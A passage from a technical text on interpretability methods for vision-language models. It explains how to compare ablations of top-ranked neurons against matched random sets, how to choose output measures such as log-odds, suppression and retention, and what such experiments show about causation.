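A different rival comparison comes from He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*. They used two small models, InternVL3-1B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and their "neurons" are entries of the residual stream, not feed-forward units. For each image and question, they calculated how strongly each pair of entries in a layer correlated across the token positions. An entry's degree is the sum of the absolute values of its correlations with all the others:

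d_i = Σ_j |corr(i, j)|

They then zeroed the 1 percent of entries with the highest degree, the 1 percent with the largest activations, or a random 1 percent. On both question sets, TDIUC and CLEVR, zeroing the highest-degree entries lowered accuracy most.

All three groups come from one layer, so depth can't explain the difference. Zeroing the entries with the largest activations also removes nearly the longest vector possible for that number of entries. Perturbation size should therefore have made the activation ranking more damaging, but the degree ranking did more damage. However, the finding concerns answers to questions about colours, sports and numbers of objects, and a high degree doesn't tie an entry to any particular concept.

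### How many random neurons do the same damage

Researchers can also keep adding random neurons until their effect equals that of the top-ranked set, as Ji and colleagues did for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last column of the table shows perplexity on C4, a collection of web text.

| Neurons zeroed | MMLU accuracy (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 49.6 | 11.8 |
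| 1,408 random | 70.5 | 47.8 | 12.0 |
| 8,576 random | 57.9 | 22.0 | 14.9 |
| 43,136 random | 21.4 | 0 | 142 |
| 71,936 random | 18.6 | 0 | 447 |
| 100,800 random | 4.4 | 0 | 1,647 |
| 144,064 random | 0 | 0 | 7,910 |
| 90 keystone | 0 | 0 | 522 |

Bringing all four benchmark scores to zero took 144,064 random neurons, compared with 90 keystone neurons, a ratio of about 1,600. Measured by perplexity, the ratio is between about 800 and 1,100. By any of these measures, the keystone neurons matter far more than the average neuron.

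In the LLaVA example with 500 important neurons, a random set would need about 5,500 neurons to include five of them on average. That set would also include thousands of neurons with small effects that might add up. So an equal drop in the probability of "horse" wouldn't mean that the top-ranked and random sets had damaged the model in the same way.

### How many random sets to draw

Many comparisons use a single random set. If the top-ranked set were itself just another random draw, it would have an even chance of doing more damage than the other one. The p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the hypothesis is true) is therefore at least 0.5, however large the difference. With R random sets, of which b do at least as much damage as the top-ranked one, the one-sided p-value is

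p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

The smallest possible value is 1/(R + 1), which is 0.5 for one set, 0.09 for ten, 0.05 for 19 and 0.01 for 99.

The formula uses only the order of the sets. Counting how many standard deviations separate the top-ranked set from the random average would also use the distance between them, but this works poorly for small sets, because most have no effect and a few have a large one. In the LLaVA example, 19 random sets of five would all miss the 500 important neurons 92 percent of the time. The standard deviation of their effects would then be zero, so even a trivial effect of the top-ranked set would be infinitely many standard deviations from the average. The researcher would need about 660 random sets for a 95 percent chance that at least one changes the caption.

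Drawing more sets doesn't make the comparison stricter. With 999 uniform random sets, the p-value can be as low as 0.001, but it is still evidence against the hypothesis that the top-ranked neurons are an ordinary sample of all neurons. If the researcher draws the 999 sets from matched bins, a low p-value is evidence against the more interesting hypothesis that the top-ranked neurons are an ordinary sample of neurons with the same layer and perturbation size.

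A single random draw can give odd results, as some of those in Ji and colleagues' study show. Zeroing 126 random neurons in Qwen3-8B left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged, at 82.4 percent instead of 82.1, but cut mathematics accuracy from 94.2 to 63.8 percent. Perhaps the draw included a neuron that matters for long calculations. The researchers give no spread across draws for this comparison, so we can't tell whether other random sets would have had the same effect.

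### Variation between inputs and between draws

A test can also produce a small p-value because it treats one random set as representative of all random sets. Verma and colleagues identified neurons that were active mainly for one language, then shuffled the words of each sentence and repeated the search. They zeroed either the neurons found in both searches or those found only with normal word order, and measured perplexity on 100 sentences per language. The table gives perplexity after the intervention divided by perplexity before it, for Llama-3.2-1B.

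| Language | Neurons found | Selected neurons | Random neurons | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Both times | 1.116 | 0.954 | 1.5 × 10^−50 |
| English | Normal order only | 0.963 | 1.044 | 3.0 × 10^−48 |
| Hindi | Both times | 2.786 | 1.055 | 2.2 × 10^−19 |
| Hindi | Normal order only | 1.083 | 0.947 | 4.1 × 10^−40 |
| French | Both times | 1.118 | 1.030 | 5.4 × 10^−6 |
| French | Normal order only | 0.935 | 0.957 | 2.8 × 10^−10 |
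| Chinese | Both times | 1.217 | 0.960 | 2.4 × 10^−17 |
| Chinese | Normal order only | 0.936 | 0.982 | 5.7 × 10^−17 |

The p-values come from paired t-tests, which compare the two interventions sentence by sentence. Pairing helps because sentences, like images, differ greatly in how easily an intervention affects them. For example, disturbing the top-ranked neurons might lower the probability of "horse" by 70, 40, 55 and 25 points on four photographs, while disturbing a matched set lowers it by 50, 22, 34 and 8. The average difference is 19 points. Treating the two groups as unrelated gives that difference a standard error of 13 points, which leaves the result in doubt. Pairing instead uses the differences on the individual photographs, which are 20, 18, 21 and 17, and their average has a standard error of only 0.9 points.

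However, the paired test only shows that these two particular sets of neurons have different effects. It doesn't show that another random set would have given the same result. In the second row of the table, the selected English neurons gave a ratio of 0.963 and the random ones 1.044. The random set in the first row, also for English, gave 0.954. If the researchers had compared the selected neurons with that set, the difference would have changed sign. (The two random sets probably differ in size, since each has as many neurons as the selected set beside it.)

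The eight random results in the table range from 0.947 to 1.055, with a standard deviation of about 0.045. If each comes from a single draw, they roughly show how much random sets vary. The results for all four groups of neurons found both times are above that range, Hindi by a wide margin, so the study's main finding holds under this rougher test. The results for the groups found only with normal word order are inside the range or just outside it, despite p-values as low as 10^−48. In the larger Llama-3-8B, zeroing the French neurons found both times had almost the same effect as zeroing random ones, with ratios of 0.959 and 0.955 and a p-value of 0.81.

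More inputs can't remove the variation between draws. With n inputs and R random sets, the variance of the average random effect is roughly

σ²_draw / R + σ²_input / n

With one random set, increasing the number of test sentences from 100 to 10,000 doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which neurons were drawn. If results vary between draws with a standard deviation of 0.045, averaging over 20 random sets would reduce this uncertainty to 0.01.

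Captioning studies that rank neurons separately for each image can, with little extra computation, also draw a new random set for each image, so that the variation between images includes the variation between draws. If the top-ranked neurons do more damage than one random set, the p-value is 0.5 for a single image, but if they do so on all five of five images, the combined p-value is (1/2)^5, or about 0.03. Pan and colleagues would meet this standard with their five photographs if they drew new random neurons for each one and didn't choose the photographs based on the results.

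### Fixing the number of neurons in advance

Schwettmann and colleagues removed eight different numbers of neurons, from 50 to 6,400. Suppose a researcher tries eight sizes, compares the top-ranked neurons with 19 random sets at each size, and reports only the size with the clearest result. If the eight tests were independent, a ranking no better than random would have a 34 percent chance of reaching a p-value of 0.05 for at least one size. The real chance is lower because the larger sets contain the smaller ones, but it is still above 5 percent.

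The same problem can arise with layers. He and colleagues present their comparison at layer 11 of InternVL3-1B and layer 0 of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where zeroing high-degree entries had the strongest effect. Because they chose these layers for that effect, the difference from random entries is probably smaller at a typical layer.

The simplest remedy is to choose the number of neurons and the layers on one set of images and run the comparison on another. A researcher with too few images for that can choose the best size for each random list as well as for the top-ranked list. This means extending each random list through all eight sizes, finding the size at which it stands out most from the other lists, and comparing the top-ranked list at its best size with the random lists at theirs.

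## Measuring the change in the output: the lost concept and the rest of the caption

Even with a well-matched comparison set, the result depends on how the researcher measures the change in the output. Measures of a single word, such as its probability, can detect small effects but do not cover the rest of the caption. A word's disappearance from the whole caption is easy to count but can have several causes.

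### Logit and probability

Suppose that removing a set of neurons lowers the logit of "horse" by 3, while "cow" stays at 7 and "dog" at 6. How far the probability of "horse" falls depends on its logit at the start:

| Logit of "horse" | Probability before (%) | Probability after (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 → 12 | 99.95 | 99.1 | −0.9 |
| 12 → 9 | 99.1 | 84.4 | −14.7 |
| 9 → 6 | 84.4 | 21.2 | −63.2 |
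| 6 → 3 | 21.2 | 1.3 | −19.9 |

A researcher who recorded only probabilities would conclude from the first row that these neurons hardly matter, but in the third row the same drop makes the model write "cow". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of competing objectives in Llama 2, gives a more extreme example, in which raising a probability from 99 to 99.9999 percent requires adding 9.22 to the logit.

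*Forbidden Facts* describes a measure that avoids this problem, the log-odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = y_t − ln Σ_{k≠t} exp(y_k)

Here y_t is the logit of the target token, and the sum covers all other tokens. The log-odds fall by exactly 3 in every row of the table. Log-odds also help interpret relative drops in probability, such as the 80 percent average that Schwettmann and colleagues reported. An 80 percent drop lowers the log-odds by 6.0 if the noun's probability started at 99 percent, by 2.2 if it started at 50 percent, and by 1.7 if it started at 5 percent.

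The logit of "horse" has a different weakness, since it can rise without changing the output, as it does when every logit rises by 1. Many researchers therefore use the logit difference, here the logit of "horse" minus that of "cow". Neurons that promote all animals equally don't affect this difference, so it isolates what favours "horse" over "cow". Zhang and Nanda (2023) also recommend it in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, because a component that promotes all names shouldn't count as part of the mechanism that picks the right one.

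The choice of measure can change where an effect seems to be. Zhang and Nanda copied feed-forward outputs between runs of GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The effects at the last token of the landmark's name were 4.33 times as large as those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference.

Heimersheim and Nanda also found a flaw in the logit difference. In the experiments they consider, the model starts with a wrong answer, and researchers look for activations that restore the right one. Damage that flattens all the logits reduces the wrong answer's lead, which can look like a partial recovery. They list probability and correctness as free of this problem, but those measures lose that advantage in a captioning test, where the researcher is looking for the loss of a correct word. If damage made all of LLaVA's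 roughly 32,000 tokens equally likely, the probability of "horse" would fall to 0.003 percent, and a perfectly targeted intervention might lower it just as much.

Comparing the full probability distributions helps separate the two cases. Zhang and Nanda include the Kullback-Leibler divergence among their measures because it covers the whole output. A researcher could feed the original caption word by word to both the intact and the damaged model and compute the divergence between their predictions at each position. Damaging neurons specific to "horse" should produce a large divergence where that word is due and small ones at "in" and "field".

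### What a new caption can show

With greedy decoding, "horse" stays in the caption until another token's logit exceeds its own. If "horse" starts with a logit of 9 and "cow" has 7, lowering the "horse" logit by 1.9 leaves the caption unchanged, while lowering it by 2.1 changes the word to "cow". The probability of "horse" is similar in the two cases, at 45 and 40 percent. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that all-or-nothing measures, such as whether the word changes, can hide real contributors or give all the credit to the one that happens to cross the threshold. They still consider these measures suitable for confirming a hypothesis, because researchers often want to explain the model's final answer.

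Researchers measure how much of a caption has changed by comparing it with a reference caption. BLEU is based on the share of the new caption's word sequences that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for short captions. ROUGE mainly measures how much of the reference reappears in the new caption. BERTScore compares vectors for the words, so "pony" counts as close to "horse".

The next table compares some possible captions with the original, "a horse in a field":

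| New caption | "Horse" gone? | "Field" present? | Share of original words kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cow in a field | Yes | Yes | 4/5 |
| a pony in a field | Yes | Yes | 4/5 |
| a horse on a beach | No | No | 3/5 |
| field field field the the | Yes | Yes | 1/5 |
| (empty) | Yes | No | 0 |

The first two captions overlap equally with the original, although the model still recognises a horse of some kind in the second. The fourth passes both word checks but is gibberish, and its low overlap with the original shows the damage. Overlap alone can't show which word disappeared.

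CLIPScore compares a caption with the image and needs no reference caption. For an image of a horse in a field, the score should fall when the caption says "cow" instead of "horse", but it would also fall if the model got the field wrong. And a short caption such as "a field" might match the image fairly well despite leaving out the horse.

None of these scores measures fluency directly. Perplexity is a better measure, especially when computed with an undamaged language model. But a caption that keeps repeating one phrase can have low perplexity, because each repetition is easy to predict. Counting repeated phrases would catch such cases.

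### Suppression and retention together

Any intervention that destroys the model's ability to write also removes the word "horse" from its captions. Suppression, the share of captions from which the target concept disappears, therefore needs to be interpreted together with retention, the share in which other concepts are still named correctly.

Suppose that an intervention removes every object from its caption with the same probability q. Suppression is then q, retention is 1 − q, and they add up to 1. The excess over 1 shows how much more often the target disappears than other objects do:

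suppression − (1 − retention) = suppression + retention − 1

The excess is 0 both for an intervention that does nothing and for one that destroys every caption. It is 1 if the target always disappears and other objects never do.

Researchers can measure retention in the same photograph, by checking whether the caption of a horse in a field still mentions the field, or in other photographs, by checking whether the model still names a cup. The second test can be too easy to pass with zero ablation. Neurons that are active only for horse photographs are already near zero when the model describes a cup, so setting them to zero changes little. Ablating them could still affect every word in the captions of horse photographs, and only the first test would show this.

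### Sato and Takagi's experiment

Sato and Takagi measured suppression and retention in MiniGPT-4, using the 90 COCO photographs they had used to develop their two-stage filter. They compared the filter with their versions of the rankings by Schwettmann and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues. For each photograph, they took as many top neurons from these two rankings as the filter had selected.

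They then added noise to the activations of these neurons at every image position. The noise came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 40, 80 or 120, with ten draws at each level. The model wrote captions of up to 32 tokens with greedy decoding, so the captions differed between draws only because of the noise.

Each object has three photographs and therefore three groups of neurons. The researchers averaged over the groups and all relevant photographs, so a suppression figure for one object at one noise level appears to cover 3 × 3 × 10 = 90 captions. They measured retention on photographs of the other objects. They chose photographs whose original captions name the object, so without noise, suppression should be 0 and retention should be 1.

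The averages over all objects and noise levels were:

| Ranking | Suppression | Retention | Excess of target losses over other losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and Takagi | 0.771 | 0.696 | 0.467 |
| Schwettmann and colleagues | 0.746 | 0.374 | 0.120 |
| Pan and colleagues | 0.372 | 0.735 | 0.107 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The first two rankings are almost equal on suppression alone. But adding noise to the neurons from Schwettmann and colleagues' ranking also removed the object from about 63 percent of the other captions, compared with 30 percent for the two-stage filter.

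Sato and Takagi summarise each ranking by the mean of suppression and retention, which is 0.734 for their filter, 0.560 for Schwettmann and colleagues' ranking and 0.554 for Pan and colleagues'. An intervention with no effect scores 0.5, as does one that destroys every caption. The other two rankings therefore did only slightly better than an intervention with no effect specific to the concept.

Even with the two-stage filter, the captions lose other objects in 30 percent of cases, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that these neurons have "minimal impact on other knowledge".

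The results for single objects vary widely. Each cell below gives suppression followed by retention:

| Object and ranking | Noise 40 | Noise 80 | Noise 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed, Sato and Takagi | 0.74 / 0.83 | 0.96 / 0.76 | 0.97 / 0.68 |
| Bed, Schwettmann and colleagues | 0.49 / 0.77 | 0.17 / 0.53 | 0.23 / 0.34 |
| Bed, Pan and colleagues | 0.01 / 0.85 | 0.00 / 0.82 | 0.00 / 0.80 |
| Bear, Sato and Takagi | 0.11 / 0.77 | 0.54 / 0.68 | 0.79 / 0.61 |
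| Bear, Schwettmann and colleagues | 0.49 / 0.35 | 0.76 / 0.01 | 0.92 / 0.00 |
| Bear, Pan and colleagues | 0.00 / 0.81 | 0.10 / 0.75 | 0.21 / 0.72 |

For "bear", Schwettmann and colleagues' ranking reached a suppression of 0.92 at the highest noise level, more than the two-stage filter did. But retention was zero, so the model no longer named any of the other objects. In one example at noise level 80, the caption reads "The image shows a" followed by the letter R repeated to the end.

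With the same ranking, increasing the noise from 40 to 80 oddly lowered suppression of "bed" from 0.49 to 0.17, while retention also fell. An example caption, which degenerates into "Bed Bath and Bed Bath and Bed Bath", suggests why. It still contains the word "bed", so it counts as a failure to suppress the concept. Counting words can therefore make a broken caption look like a success for one concept and a failure for another.

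The two-stage filter also did poorly for "bear" at the lowest noise level. The bear disappeared from 11 percent of its captions, while other objects disappeared from 23 percent of theirs, so the neurons selected for bears did more damage to the other captions. Bears disappeared more often than other objects only at the higher noise levels.

The printed captions show what successful suppression can look like. When noise was added to the two-stage neurons, one caption described "a large, dark-haired man" on a rocky outcrop instead of a bear. Another no longer mentioned the bus but still described a street with trees and cars. A third lost the pizza but became "a woman holding a large, cut up, and cut up", with the last words repeating until the end. All three count as suppression, although the third is partly gibberish.

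### Similarity to a caption without the object

Sato and Takagi also removed the object from copies of the photographs, had MiniGPT-4 caption the copies without noise, and compared the noisy captions with these references. The references show how the rest of the scene should be described if only the object disappears.

| Ranking | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and Takagi | 0.461 | 0.503 | 0.437 | 0.897 |
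| Schwettmann and colleagues | 0.302 | 0.391 | 0.353 | 0.873 |
| Pan and colleagues | 0.462 | 0.503 | 0.439 | 0.897 |

ROUGE-1 compares the single words in two captions, and ROUGE-L compares the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both. The lower scores for Schwettmann and colleagues' ranking fit its low retention. But the two-stage filter and Pan and colleagues' ranking have nearly identical scores, even though the filter suppressed the target about twice as often. Evidently, these measures are not sensitive enough to the loss of one object to replace a direct check for it.

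Sato and Takagi attribute Pan and colleagues' high scores to captions that hardly changed. They could have tested this explanation by scoring the undisturbed captions, but they don't report such a score. The BERTScores differ by at most 0.025, despite retention rates of 0.37 and 0.70 or more, so a small difference in BERTScore can accompany a large difference in what the model names.

### Limits of the experiment

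The experiment did not add noise to random neurons for comparison. Noise on activations, unlike noise on output rows, affects even inactive neurons, so adding it to random neurons could also have changed many captions. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the suppression came from choosing the right neurons and how much from the noise.

The noise was also very large. The lowest level, 40, was 16 to 50 times the activation thresholds of 0.8 to 2.5 that Sato and Takagi used to select neurons. For a neuron whose activation fell from 2.2 to 0.3 when the horse disappeared, noise at this level would typically be about 18 times as large as the change from setting the neuron to zero. Noise this large pushes a neuron far outside its normal range, so it could affect the caption even if the neuron's ordinary activity doesn't.

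The description of the noise also leaves unclear whether all the selected neurons share the same noise. It mentions one vector with a number for each image position. If the neurons shared this vector, the noise would push all of them up or all of them down at any given position. Neurons with similar output rows would then reinforce each other, so N of them could together move the residual stream N times as far as one. With separate noise for each neuron, the factor would typically be only √N. If the noise is shared, a ranking that selects similar neurons would therefore cause a larger disturbance than a selection of the same number of dissimilar neurons.

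The comparison between rankings also has problems. Sato and Takagi averaged Pan and colleagues' score over image positions, which picked mainly neurons in the final layer, where the noise couldn't affect the caption. Each ranking supplied the same number of neurons, but fewer of those from Pan and colleagues' ranking could change the output. Neurons from Schwettmann and colleagues' ranking were mostly in early layers, so the noise passed through more of the model, which may partly explain the low retention for these neurons.

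The researchers also set the thresholds by hand and don't say how they chose them. If they looked at the noisy captions while adjusting the thresholds, the results for their own method would be too favourable. Setting the thresholds on one photograph and testing them on another would rule this out. The data would partly allow this, since two thirds of the suppression results come from photographs other than the one used to select the neurons, but the published averages combine these results with the rest.

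It is also unclear how the researchers decided whether a caption names an object. The original caption for the object "airplane" says "plane", so an exact match would have scored the object as missing before they added any noise. Searching for a string of letters could wrongly count an object as present, because "bus" occurs in "busy", a word in one of the noisy captions for the bus photograph. In another example, a banana on a beach chair became "a banana tree", which keeps the word but changes the object. Fixing a list of accepted words for each object in advance would remove some of this ambiguity, and human readers could judge the remaining cases.

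### Colour words and caption quality in Head Pursuit

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) reports both the loss of the concept and the effect on the rest of the caption, along with the variation between random sets. It studies attention heads instead of neurons, but the same way of reporting would work for neurons.

To find heads related to colours in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, they reconstructed each head's outputs at the image patches as combinations of the unembedding vectors for colour words, and ranked the heads by how much of the variation in their outputs this explained. They then reversed the sign of the top heads' outputs while the model captioned photographs from Flickr30k. This moves the residual stream twice as far as setting the outputs to zero.

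They counted the colour words in each caption and measured its overall quality with CIDEr, which compares a caption with several written by people and gives more weight to word sequences that are rare in the collection. For comparison, they drew ten random sets of heads that matched the selected set in the number of heads per layer but shared none of its heads. They also tested heads from a simpler ranking, the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to a head's output and averages the logits of the colour words.

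In the table, 1 is the value without intervention. For random heads, the table gives the median across the sets, with the interquartile range in brackets.

| Heads reversed | Ranking | Colour words | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Selected | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| 8 | Logit lens | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 8 | Random | 1.09 (1.04–1.11) | 0.99 (0.99–1.00) |
| 16 | Selected | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| 16 | Logit lens | 0.76 | 0.92 |
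| 16 | Random | 1.15 (1.02–1.21) | 0.99 (0.99–1.00) |
| 32 | Selected | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| 32 | Logit lens | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| 32 | Random | 1.21 (1.08–1.34) | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) |

Reversing eight selected heads removed 73 percent of the colour words and lowered CIDEr by 4 percent. In one example, "a dachshund in a pink sweater" became "a dachshund in a sweater". Some of the drop in CIDEr is probably unavoidable, because the reference captions mention colours too. Reversing 32 heads lowered CIDEr by 20 percent but removed only slightly more colour words. The eight-head result is therefore the clearest evidence that the intervention acts specifically on colour words.

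The logit lens results show why the second measure matters even when captions stay readable. With 32 heads, the logit lens ranking lowered CIDEr almost exactly as much as the main ranking did, but it left 54 percent of the colour words, compared with 14 percent for the main ranking.

The researchers also multiplied the selected heads' outputs by 5. With 32 heads, the number of colour words rose to 2.44 times the original, while CIDEr fell to 0.89. General damage is less likely to explain an increase than a loss, but a word count can still be misleading. When they amplified heads for quantities, "Two men holding a large check" became "Two Two men" with a cheque for ten thousand dollars. The repeated word and the invented amount both add to the count.

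The results were less clear in other models. Basile and colleagues reversed 32 heads in Gemma3-12B. Reversing the selected heads left the number of colour words at 1.06 times the original, while reversing random heads cut it to a median of 0.27 times. But the random heads' median CIDEr was 0.25, compared with 0.68 for the selected heads, so the colours disappeared along with most of the caption's content. Counting colour words alone would therefore make the random heads seem to control colour.

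For these additional models, the researchers report only settings in which their own ranking kept CIDEr above 0.5. This excludes badly damaged captions, but it also excludes cases in which the selected heads caused the damage. The results therefore show more about what the method can achieve with a suitable number of heads than about how it performs with an arbitrary number.

### Neurons that every caption needs

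An intervention can have a large effect without being specific to any concept. Lu and colleagues destroyed LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions by disabling five neurons. They ranked neurons separately for ten categories of photographs, including dogs, cups and trains, using 300 photographs per category for the ranking and another 100 for testing. The same five neurons caused the collapse in every category. Three are in layer 1 of the language model and two are in layer 30, counting from 0. Disabling them also caused a collapse when the input was only text.

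If we counted only the word "dog" in captions for photographs of dogs, these neurons would have a suppression of 1. Lu and colleagues mention in footnotes, without giving figures, that equally many random neurons had a negligible effect. But for the top-ranked neurons, retention in the other nine categories would be 0. The difference between target losses and other losses would therefore be 0, the same as if the researchers had removed nothing.

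The collapse also shows why fluency and image-text match need separate measures. On photographs of cars, the CLIP score fell from 31 to 21 as the researchers disabled the first four neurons, and stray tokens such as "archivi" appeared in the text, but perplexity stayed about the same. Perplexity rose by several orders of magnitude only when they disabled the fifth neuron, so a researcher who recorded only perplexity would have missed the earlier deterioration.

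How Lu and colleagues computed perplexity may explain part of this. Their formula scores the text that the damaged model writes, although their description suggests that they scored the original model's output. If the formula is correct, a stable value means only that the damaged model still assigned high probability to its own text, even if that text was strange.

A CLIP score threshold chosen for one model may not suit another. Lu and colleagues treated scores of 22 or less as no better than a random pairing of image and text, and their undamaged LLaVA captions scored between 28 and 32. In Schwettmann and colleagues' model, however, ordinary captions averaged only 23.62. The score is undefined for an empty caption, so Lu and colleagues counted that case as a fall of 100 percent.

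Their tests on LLaVA's visual components produced a different kind of failure. The CLIP score fell below 22 only after they removed 17 to 30 percent of the candidate neurons in the image encoder, or 61 to 97 percent of those in the projector. Perplexity rose at most about fivefold, so the captions probably stayed fluent. But a fluent caption that no longer fits the image is not evidence about a particular concept, because a model that has lost most of its visual information may fail to mention any of the objects in the image.

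Three checks could identify many of these cases before the main comparison. The researcher could ask the damaged model a text-only question, have it describe photographs without the target object, and check whether its description of the original photograph still mentions the other objects. If removing a set of neurons stops the model from answering the text-only question, those neurons are poor candidates for "dog" neurons, even if removing them reliably makes the dog disappear from the caption.

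## What a difference from random neurons shows about cause

Suppose that an experiment passes all these checks. Disturbing the top-ranked neurons removes "horse" from the caption but leaves the field and the grammar intact, and disturbing a well-matched random set changes nothing. The usual argument then has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Disturbing the top-ranked neurons removes the concept from the caption.
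2. Disturbing comparable neurons does not.
3. Therefore, the top-ranked neurons are responsible for the concept.

The premises describe what happens to a word when a researcher disturbs some neurons, but the conclusion is about what those neurons do undisturbed. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "responsible" means.

### Necessary, sufficient and contributing causes

A set of neurons is necessary for "horse" in a given run if the model stops writing the word when a researcher removes the set. The set is sufficient if giving its neurons the activations they have on a horse photograph makes the model write "horse" about a picture with no horse. It is a contributing cause if it increases the word's lead, which is the logit of "horse" minus that of its closest competitor, even if the model would have written the word without that increase.

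The first premise supports necessity only for the set of neurons as a whole, in the runs tested and with that kind of intervention. If removing five neurons removes the word "horse" from the description, four of them may have had nothing to do with it. Adding large noise to the neurons gives weaker support than removing them, because noise can suppress the word even if the model doesn't need the neurons' ordinary activity.

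The second premise rules out the possibility that any comparable set of neurons would have been just as necessary. Neither premise shows whether the neurons are sufficient, because neither involves adding activity that the neurons lacked.

If removing the set of neurons changes "horse" to "cow" in the caption, the set must have helped "horse" score higher than "cow". But a neuron can contribute a great deal even if the caption stays the same when it is removed.

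### When other neurons make up the difference

Suppose that "horse" leads "cow" by 4 logits, and that neurons G and H each add 3 to that lead. If these are the only two words that could follow, removing the neurons has the following effects:

| Neurons removed | Lead of "horse" | Probability of "horse" (%) | Caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 98 | a horse in a field |
| G | 1 | 73 | a horse in a field |
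| H | 1 | 73 | a horse in a field |
| G and H | −2 | 12 | a cow in a field |

Removing both neurons changes the caption, but removing either one alone does not. A researcher who removed one neuron at a time and only read the captions would therefore conclude that neither matters. If they also recorded the lead, they would see that each neuron contributes 3 to it.

The same threshold can exaggerate the contrast with random neurons. If removing the top-ranked set lowers the logit for "horse" by 4.1 and removing a matched random set lowers it by 3.9, both premises are true of that photograph, even though the two sets contribute almost equally.

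Later layers can also compensate for damage, which interpretability researchers call self-repair. Even the lead can then fail to show a neuron's contribution. Suppose that G supplies 3 of the lead's 4 logits, and that J, a neuron in a later layer, adds 3 only when G's output is missing. Removing G alone leaves the lead at 4 because J replaces the lost 3 logits, and removing J alone leaves it at 4 because J was inactive. Removing both lowers it to 1.

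A researcher can measure what G contributed in the undisturbed run by removing G and holding all later neurons at their original activations. J then stays inactive, and the lead falls to 1. This isolates G's direct effect, which the contribution score estimates. Ordinary removal instead shows how the model would perform without G.

Some repair happens without a backup neuron, because the model rescales the residual vector before it computes the logits. Suppose that removing a neuron shortens the final residual vector from 50 to 45 and, before rescaling, lowers the lead from 4 to 3. Rescaling then enlarges what remains by a ninth, which raises the lead from 3 to 3.33 and recovers a third of the loss.

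Removing neurons in groups makes it harder for the remaining neurons to compensate, which may be one reason Schwettmann and colleagues had to remove thousands to reduce the probability by 80 percent. But removing larger groups is also more likely to cause general damage.

### Neurons that serve several concepts

Calling neurons responsible for "horse" suggests that they have little effect on other words, which neither premise implies. A neuron could raise the lead of "horse" by 3 on one photograph and the lead of "seven" by 3 on a photograph of a front door. The comparison with random neurons would give the same result in both cases.

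Basile and colleagues found this kind of sharing among attention heads. They selected heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B for each of six image classification datasets, then reversed the sign of those heads' outputs while the model classified images from the other datasets. The heads selected for two datasets of digits overlapped considerably, as did those for two datasets of satellite and aerial images. Reversing the outputs of the heads selected for digits also lowered accuracy on traffic signs, which look different from handwritten digits but many of which contain numbers.

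A researcher who had tested the digit heads only on traffic signs might have called them traffic-sign heads, and a comparison with random heads would probably have supported the name. Measuring retention can reveal that concepts share heads, but only for the concepts the researcher thinks to test.

### Seeing a horse and saying "horse"

Neurons can also be necessary for producing the word "horse" without helping the model recognize a horse in an image. They may help produce the word wherever it fits, whether the model is describing a photograph or continuing a sentence about foals. This is especially plausible in GPT-J, which had learned only from text, so the neurons whose output rows promote "horses" must have learned to do so from text.

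A researcher can repeat the intervention on a text-only prompt that calls for the same word, such as "A foal grows up to be a", to distinguish an effect on recognizing the concept in the image from an effect on producing the word.

| Effect on the caption | Effect on the text completion | Likely role of the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| "Horse" disappears | "Horse" stays | They carry information from the image |
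| "Horse" disappears | "Horse" disappears | They write the word or represent the concept, whatever its source |
| "Horse" stays | "Horse" disappears | They matter for the sentence, but the image provides enough other support |

The lead matters here too. If "horse" leads by 2 in the caption and by 9 in the sentence, removing neurons that add 3 in both cases removes "horse" only from the caption. The neurons then seem visual, although they have the same effect in both cases. Comparing the drops in log-odds avoids this mistake. Suppose that removing the top-ranked neurons lowers the log-odds of "horse" by 4.0 on the photograph and 3.4 on the sentence, while removing matched random neurons lowers them by 0.5 in each. The top-ranked neurons' excess effect is 3.5 with the image and 2.9 without it, so only 0.6 depends on the image.

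A complementary test is to ask the model a question that requires seeing the horse but not naming it, such as "Does the animal in this picture have a mane?" If "horse" disappears from the caption but the model still answers correctly, the damage probably affects its ability to name the horse rather than to see it. The question shouldn't contain the word "horse", because reading it could activate the same neurons.

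Lu and colleagues used a text-only check to show that the five neurons LLaVA can't write without are not specific to vision. But they studied a general collapse in the model's writing, not the loss of one word.

Activations give some idea of how common shared neurons are. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, examined all 352,256 feed-forward neurons in the language model of LLaVA-1.5-7B. For each neuron, they took the 50 samples that activated it most, from 23,000 images with descriptions, and checked whether the high activations fell on image patches, on words or on both. They then estimated the probability that the neuron was of each type. With a probability above 80 percent, about 5.4 percent of neurons were visual, 14.2 percent were text neurons and 5.5 percent were multimodal. Another 5.7 percent responded strongly to neither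 images nor text, which leaves more than two thirds without a clear type.

One of the multimodal neurons, number 1410 in layer 7, responds to aeroplanes and airports in both pictures and words. Multimodal neurons were most common in the higher layers, where Pan and colleagues found most of their top-ranked neurons. If the top-ranked neurons are also multimodal, removing them would probably affect text-only prompts too.

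The activations can't replace the intervention, however. The words came from descriptions of images, so a neuron that was active on "airport" could still have been using information from the picture. Activity on a word also comes after the model has chosen it, because the model makes that choice at the position before. The neuron may therefore be responding to the word without having helped produce it.

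### Turning "cat" into "monkey"

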